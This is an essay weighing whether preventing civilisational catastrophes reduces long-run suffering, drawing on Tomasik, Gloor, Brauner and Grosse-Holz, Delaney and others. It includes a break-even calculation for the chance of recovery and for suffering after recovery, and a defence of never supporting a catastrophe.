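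The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related case in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks that the world is more democratic today than one should expect from "a reroll of history", and that a catastrophe could destroy existing democracies. He also expects that the culture that followed would be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded, but gives little evidence for this. His "reroll" is similar to Tomasik's dice image, though he cites a different essay by Tomasik.

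### Reasons to expect good values to return

Christiano is more optimistic about a rebuilt civilisation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote him as writing that successfully rebuilding after destruction should count as "recovering most of Earth's altruistic potential", though he would hate for the destruction to happen. By their account, he expects a civilisation that keeps reflecting on morality to arrive at very good values. He also cares directly about what other people would value after such reflection, and is willing to give up judgements peculiar to himself. Christiano (2013) makes a related argument against campaigns to change society's long-term values in *Against moral advocacy*, saying that success wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

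Christiano's argument offers little comfort to negative utilitarians, because the priority they give to suffering is the kind of minority judgement he would be willing to give up. But if neither today's society nor a rebuilt one shares that priority, they may lose little when one replaces the other. Each society's willingness to bargain with minorities matters more to them.

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who writes on suffering-focused ethics, raised a different objection in conversation with Tomasik. Colonising space takes a great deal of cooperation, so survivors of a near-extinction, or another species, could not manage it while fighting endlessly among themselves. Those who succeeded might therefore be more moral or peaceful than people are now. Tomasik replies that a civilisation could also control infighting through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty within a group that doesn't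 extend to outsiders. The Soviet Union, which put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, is some evidence for his view, although reaching orbit is much easier than colonising space. Knutsson's argument gives some reason to expect order in a spacefaring society, but much less reason to expect concern for beings that have no power to disrupt it, such as animals or computer programs that can suffer.

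The most detailed challenge is a more recent post, *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* by Oscar Delaney (OscarD, 2026), which responds to Beckstead and MacAskill rather than Tomasik. Delaney imagines that a country losing the race to superintelligence starts a war, and that a nuclear winter then reduces the world's population to under a billion. He thinks it is too hasty to assume that the survivors' values and institutions would be worse.

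Delaney argues that democracies would not suffer disproportionately. Nuclear weapons would devastate the United States and Europe, but China and Russia would also suffer badly. The places most likely to cope, which he identified partly by querying language models, include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America. They are far from likely targets, the ocean keeps them warmer, and they can produce a lot of food relative to their population. They are also unusually democratic. If industry returned within decades or a few centuries, their people might still remember democracy and want it back.

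Tomasik agrees with MacAskill that a rebuilt world would probably be less democratic than today's, but he still expects it to be democratic. He bases this partly on *Why Nations Fail*. If many isolated communities survived, the outcome would depend on the politics of the one that reindustrialised and spread, and inclusive institutions would give a community an advantage.

Delaney also tried to count how often democracy had arisen without influence from an earlier democracy. He had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each for how democratic it was and how closely it was connected to earlier democracies. This gave about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala (a state in what is now Mexico). He concluded that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.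 Taken at face value, a rate of 4 in 74 implies an 86% chance that at least one of 36 societies would do so.

That figure is weak evidence, as Delaney says himself, and he checked only the borderline cases by hand. Neighbouring civilisations influenced one another, so the 74 cases aren't independent, and it is hard to say what counts as democratic in an ancient state. The count also covers whether democracy appears somewhere, but his argument requires it to appear in the society that inherits the world. The count does suggest that democracy wasn't a single lucky accident in Athens.

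Delaney expects little change in values more broadly. He thinks ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but that cooperative communities would survive better over several years. He expects values to regress only partway to the mean, because survivors would pass on convictions such as the wrongness of slavery. In the terms used above, he thinks *k* is well above zero.

Even if good values eventually return after a catastrophe, they may return too late. In a comment under Delaney's post, Denkenberger warned that a damaged world might be more susceptible to global totalitarianism, which could become permanent. He also worried that temporarily worse values could become locked in by influencing AGI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the common objection that, extinction aside, the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods. If AGI could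 enforce commitments indefinitely, as MacAskill believes, this objection is weaker, because the effects of a catastrophe would have to wash out before AGI arrived.

A smaller catastrophe could do more lasting damage to values than a larger one, because a civilisation that was frightened but had not collapsed might build AGI within a few years, while its fear and hostility were at their height. After a collapse, people would probably have centuries to recover their better attitudes before they could build AGI.

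### Silver linings

Tomasik also lists ways a catastrophe might improve the future, though he insists that nobody should support one for that reason. Some of the people he knows who care most about suffering have been through severe trauma or depression, so hardship might make a society more compassionate. This is in tension with his claim that desperate people have less concern to spare for others, and he doesn't say which effect would be larger.

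A common danger might also bring enemies together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of campers began to cooperate when they faced problems they could only solve together. Tomasik wonders whether climate change could give countries practice in cooperating before they have to do so on AGI. But the campers' problems affected both groups equally, whereas a real disaster may give one side an advantage to exploit, as in the conflicts that escalated in Ide's study. The COVID-19 pandemic was a partial test. MacAskill judges the world not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before, and thinks the politics of pandemics have become worse.

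A society that rebuilt without easy oil might also be more democratic. Some political scientists believe in a "resource curse", in which wealth from oil and minerals encourages authoritarian rule. As Tomasik notes, other studies find that authoritarian governments simply exploit their resources faster, or even that resources are a blessing. The lack of easy oil would also make recovery harder.

Tomasik thought a catastrophe might give society more time for reflection, which could be either good or bad. In a comment on Beckstead's post, Sören Mindermann made a stronger case for the benefits of this extra time. He argued that a setback of a few hundred years might be the only way to a good outcome if society would otherwise reach technologies such as AI before its institutions were ready. Beckstead doubted that a catastrophe would slow technological progress more than social progress. He also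 thought much of the preparation for a technology becomes easier as the technology gets closer, so extra time early on is worth less than it seems.

They also disagreed about whether a catastrophe would serve as a warning. Beckstead had argued that people learn narrow lessons. Advocates of biosecurity often invoke the 1918 flu, but the flu did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Mindermann replied that the flu wasn't a failure of global coordination, and that a disaster caused by such a failure might teach people to coordinate better. Beckstead answered that coordination failures had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, and that those wars had done little to help countries cooperate on problems like climate change.

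Another commenter, Colin Rust, raised the Black Death, which historians usually credit with improving life for the survivors in Western Europe. With fewer workers, wages rose, serfdom declined and people had more reason to invent labour-saving tools. Beckstead accepted that this might be true but thought it a poor guide to the present, because the plague struck before rapid progress began and so had none to disrupt. The plague also left land and buildings intact for fewer people to share, as a modern pandemic might, whereas a nuclear war would destroy cities and ruin harvests.

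Tomasik calls accepting harm now to prevent worse harm later "inoculation", and gives the founding of the United Nations as one example. He generally finds the opposite pattern, the slippery slope, more convincing. Wars tend to lead to more wars, and modest reforms in animal welfare, for example, can build a culture that goes on to make larger ones. Rust's other example fits this view. He argued that crises tend to cluster, and that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 flu and the Second World War.

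## What follows for people who give priority to reducing suffering

Preventing disasters has two opposing effects on long-run suffering. Preventing a disaster that would leave enough survivors to rebuild may spare the world a more hostile route to AGI. Preventing one that would kill everyone, or leave too few people to rebuild, makes it more likely that humanity will eventually colonise space. Most people would welcome both effects, but a negative utilitarian would welcome only the first.

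In 2013, Tomasik thought it plausible that the damage to compromise mattered more than the change in the chance of colonisation, so he leaned towards prevention, though he called the question "quite unsettled". By July 2015 he was less hopeful about prevention, mainly because some risks, such as malicious biotechnology, have a real chance of killing everyone "relative to their probability of merely causing mayhem and conflict". He therefore stopped supporting work against existential risks other than those from AGI. He didn't say he had changed his mind about war, AI races or the values of survivors.

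Tomasik made an exception for AGI because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably then colonise space for its own purposes. Extinction of that kind wouldn't prevent astronomical suffering.

### Gloor's verdict and a more favourable one

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, compares the same two effects in more detail. He calls a view "downside-focused" if in practice it recommends working mainly to make bad outcomes less likely. This includes negative utilitarianism, but also, for instance, the view that preventing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

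Gloor asks how likely a disaster is to merely delay space colonisation, and how a rebuilt civilisation would compare with ours. Delay hardly matters to him, because galaxies last for billions of years. He estimates that a large biological or nuclear disaster has roughly an 80–93% chance of only delaying colonisation. Most of his doubt is about whether a disaster would kill everyone outright, rather than whether survivors could rebuild. He relied heavily on conversations with people who had studied recovery, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute, and said in the comments that he felt least knowledgeable about this part of the post.

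Tomasik thinks it "more likely than not" that things would be worse in the rebuilt civilisation, but he isn't very confident. He tentatively concludes that the gains from prevention in stability, values and avoiding arms races don't make up for the added s-risk. He also writes that preventing all biological and nuclear risks would make colonisation 10–20% more likely, but this would be true only if such a disaster were otherwise certain. This doesn't affect his conclusion, because a lower chance of disaster reduces the benefit and the harm of prevention in the same proportion.

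Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more favourable to reducing extinction risk, which they think is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They also imagine the person who should be most sceptical of it, someone who cares far more about preventing bad things than creating good ones, doesn't expect to change their mind, and has some aims opposed to most people's. They conclude that even this person should find targeted work against extinction "somewhat unexciting or neutral". The most important reason is that such work often also prevents lesser catastrophes and promotes cooperation.

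The estimate that averting catastrophes has about half the long-run value of averting extinction is less helpful to a negative utilitarian than it sounds, because a negative utilitarian sees averting extinction as harmful. A benefit half as large as that harm would still leave the total negative.

In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Tomasik's 2015 note alongside passages from Gloor and the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that advocates of strongly suffering-focused views all seem to find the question unclear. These opinions are not independent, since Tomasik commented on drafts of both Gloor's post and Brauner and Grosse-Holz's.

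Their own argument also includes a hope like Pearce's, on a larger scale. They guess a 20% chance that the universe already contains other beings or things that matter morally, and that, if it does, future people would spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving existing harm. They also assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on good aims as on directly opposed ones. Relief then takes up about 5% of the resources (0.20 × 0.25 × 39/40), against 2.5% for creating new harm. They call this two-to-one ratio an upper bound.

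Anthony DiGiovanni, who critiqued their article, thinks 10 to 1 is the highest ratio anyone can justify. The civilisations that spread furthest will probably want to create more life, which will bring more suffering. At 10 to 1, relief falls to 4.5% and new harm rises to 10%. The two are equal at about 21 to 1, and there is no good evidence on whether the true ratio is higher or lower than that.

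DiGiovanni's view of lesser catastrophes is closer to Tomasik's 2013 position than to his later one. Such catastrophes slightly reduce the chance of colonisation, but they could leave survivors with less humane values. On balance, DiGiovanni thinks that preventing the ones most likely to damage global cooperation may be promising for suffering reducers. This doesn't endorse extinction-focused work, because people who choose projects for their effect on extinction probably won't choose the best ones for preventing lesser catastrophes.

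### How much worse a rebuilt world would have to be

None of these writers works out how bad a rebuilt civilisation would have to be for prevention to reduce suffering, but a simplified calculation gives a threshold. Suppose expected suffering is 1 if no disaster happens. After a disaster, civilisation recovers with probability *r* and then produces *m* times as much suffering. If it doesn't recover, there is no suffering in space. Expected suffering after a disaster is then *r* × *m*, so prevention reduces suffering only if *r* × *m* is greater than 1.

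With Gloor's range for *r*, the rebuilt civilisation would have to produce at least 8% more suffering if *r* is 0.93 (1 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.08), or at least 25% more if *r* is 0.80 (1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25). In the worked example, a catastrophe makes an AI race 20 percentage points more likely and suffering rises by 8%, which passes the test if *r* is 0.93 but fails if it is 0.80. The table applies the test to all of Tomasik's guesses about how bad a race would be.

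| Extra suffering in a race future | *m* | *r* × *m* at *r* = 0.93 | *r* × *m* at *r* = 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 1000% | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

In the 8% example, prevention passes by less than 1% at one end of Gloor's range for *r* and fails by 13% at the other. Only the most extreme guess passes at both ends, so Gloor's pessimism is reasonable if that range is right.

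But his range may be too low. The condition is equivalent to *m* − 1 > (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, so the extra suffering after recovery must exceed the odds of no recovery. Tomasik makes a similar comparison in his note, between the chance of extinction and the chance of mere mayhem. For engineered pandemics, the 2008 survey's ratio of 5 to 1 between a billion deaths and extinction gives an *r* of 0.80 if all survivors recover. The superforecasters' ratio of 80 to 1 gives an *r* of almost 0.99, and a rebuilt world would then need to contain only about 1.3% more suffering for prevention to reduce expected suffering. By their figures, the 8% example easily meets the condition, and Tomasik gave up his earlier position too soon.

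The calculation assumes that a rebuilt civilisation is as likely to colonise space as the present one. It leaves out the suffering caused by the disaster itself, which would be tiny on a cosmic scale, and the possibility that another species might replace humans. If Tomasik's 10% guess for such a replacement is right and that species would cause as much suffering as humans, the required *m* at *r* = 0.80 falls only from 1.25 to about 1.23.

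More seriously, *r* and *m* aren't independent. The 8% figure describes a surviving society that goes on to race for AGI, so it should be paired with a high *r*. A disaster that nearly kills everyone has a lower *r*. After a very long recovery, *m* could rise above 1 only if values or institutions were worse, and they may not be. The case for prevention is therefore strongest for catastrophes that humanity would almost certainly survive, and weakest for those that come close to extinction. People who want humanity to have a long future usually have the opposite priorities.

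For AI, *r* is close to 1 even if every human dies, because the AI may colonise space instead. Work on AI risk therefore mainly changes how much suffering colonisation involves. Gloor thinks that aligning AI with human values is probably good for downside-focused views, since a compassionate AI would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid creating minds that suffer. But he worries about near misses. For example, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might try to create as many happy minds as possible and fill space with minds that aren't happy at all. He rates alignment work as roughly neutral or slightly positive if it pays no special attention to such failures, and strongly positive if it takes care to avoid them. DiGiovanni suspects, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Tomasik's exception for AGI therefore removes one objection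 to work on AI risk, but it doesn't show that all such work is beneficial.

### Leaving the decision to later generations

Gloor thinks the "option value" argument for keeping humanity alive is much weaker than its supporters believe. The argument is that the answer depends on numbers nobody knows, so wiser descendants should decide whether to colonise space. But descendants who reflect carefully and are willing to hold back would avoid most of the bad outcomes anyway, and he expects most future suffering to come from futures in which such people are not in control.

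Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, and illustrate the point with invented numbers. They suppose that, for someone focused on preventing bad things, colonisation is worth −100 if indifferent agents control the future and −10 if good agents do. If good agents would decide against colonising, the −10 becomes 0. When both kinds of agent are equally likely, this raises the expected value only from −55 to −50.

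### Never supporting a catastrophe

Even if the calculation came out against prevention, Tomasik says suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, and should probably oppose them when doing so takes very few resources. Many other people care a great deal about preventing disasters, and he thinks going against them so dramatically would be inefficient and unwise. He would rather look for ways to improve the future that everyone can accept.

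This rule is sound, but Tomasik defends it mostly by its consequences, so it seems open to challenge from anyone who believes that breaking it would have better consequences in a particular case. Gloor gives it a firmer basis. He thinks morality includes duties to respect other people's goals as well as concern for their welfare, and few people want to die in a disaster. He also points out that sabotage would be a bad policy even among people with identical values. If two altruists disagree only about how good the future will be, and each feels free to sabotage the other's work, both will end up worse off.

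DiGiovanni adds that deliberately trying to make extinction more likely could also make lesser catastrophes more likely, and would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. So even someone who considered only consequences would have strong reasons to follow the rule.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a compatible conclusion from the ethics of risk, the study of when people may expose others to danger. He sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet and doesn't regard extinction as a separate moral concern, apart from some of its indirect effects. But he holds that society should treat an involuntary extinction through mass death like any other mass death, as billions of personal disasters. People who don't care whether humanity continues can therefore still object to a catastrophe as strongly as anyone else.

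The rule allows suffering reducers to decline to fund prevention, which is different from supporting a catastrophe. Gloor suggests that work against extinction could be part of a fair compromise between moral views. People who want a long future for humanity would continue this work, and the community as a whole would also fund targeted work on s-risks to offset the expected harm to downside-focused views. This resembles the bargains Tomasik hopes for over AGI, on a much smaller scale. But suffering reducers are a minority here too, so they depend on others agreeing that they are owed something.

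### Working on cooperation directly

Even in 2013, when he leaned towards preventing catastrophes, Tomasik thought other projects were better. Work on cooperation over AGI addresses the problem directly, and he expected it to be short of money because it was a fringe subject. He also favoured work on global governance and international cooperation in general, which he thought had a shorter and clearer path to the goal. In his 2015 note he recommended promoting suffering-focused ethics and researching wild-animal and far-future suffering.

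His claim about neglect is much less convincing now that the American and Chinese governments hold talks on AI. His other reason holds up better. In the earlier calculation, lowering the chance of an AI race reduces expected suffering whether or not a disaster happens, so the argument doesn't depend on *r*. Gloor also strongly recommends AI policy to the same people, and thinks that careful, cooperative development without an arms race would be exceptionally good from all perspectives.

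Some writers who aren't focused on suffering have also moved towards improving the quality of the future. *The basic case for better futures* approximates the future's expected value as the chance that humanity survives this century multiplied by the expected value of the future if it does. It ranks work on the second factor about as highly as work on the first. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise argues that many interventions rival existential risk reduction, even for people who care most about the very long run. For a negative utilitarian, the second factor is negative, so raising the chance of survival lowers the product, but improving the future that follows survival still raises it. The two groups' priorities overlap only partly, because a project that adds happiness without reducing suffering raises the second factor only for people who value happiness.

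Knutsson proposes limiting measures against extinction to those that also reduce s-risks, or at least don't increase them. He considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks and thinks that people with many different values could agree on preventing the most dangerous wars. He suggests, for example, helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which might make later aggression less rewarding. He gives no evidence that this works. Stronger defences could also prolong a war.

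Tomasik's limit is harder to apply than it looks. He lists avoiding great wars among the measures that meet it, but he also names large-scale space colonisation as a risk factor. A war that ended humanity would also prevent colonisation, so stopping a war that might do so raises the same break-even problem. The problem is smaller for work that would make states more cooperative even if no such war were coming.

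### Shelters and other recovery measures

Tomasik's argument supports preventing catastrophes, but not disaster shelters, space colonies or other measures that help humanity recover afterwards. Such measures don't prevent the fear and disorder that make a catastrophe harmful to compromise, yet they make survivors more likely to eventually colonise space. He also worries about moral hazard, because people who expect to recover from a disaster may take less care to avoid it. He makes a possible exception for measures that substantially help keep society stable during lesser catastrophes.

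In the break-even calculation, a shelter that only raises *r* always increases expected suffering. Gloor agrees that merely making recovery more likely would be bad from a downside-focused perspective, but he doubts that any real measure has only this effect. One of his examples is alternate foods, which people could still produce after a disaster had ruined normal farming. These might speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, so that civilisation rebuilt from a higher base, which would arguably be safer.

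If a food programme raises *r* from 0.80 to 0.90, *m* must fall by about 11% to keep expected suffering the same. In the 8% example, *m* would have to fall from 1.08 to 0.96, so the rebuilt society would have to cause less suffering than one that had never had a disaster. That seems a lot to expect from a food programme. The programme looks better if it mainly prevents collapse in places where humanity would have survived anyway, because it could then lower *m* with little effect on *r*.

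A commenter on Gloor's post argued that alternate foods have two opposing effects. They make collapse less likely, which leaves less "nastiness" for AI to lock in. But if civilisation collapses anyway, they speed up recovery, which gives the nastiness less time to fade before people build AI.

The case for cooperation between moral views is also weaker for recovery than for prevention. Almost everyone alive has a personal interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Gloor argues that once civilisation has collapsed, whether it recovers several generations later matters only to people with altruistic concern for the distant future. But those people may care about it intensely, and a shelter also protects the people inside. Suffering reducers have good reason not to fund measures that mainly secure recovery, but obstructing such measures would break the same rule that forbids supporting a catastrophe.
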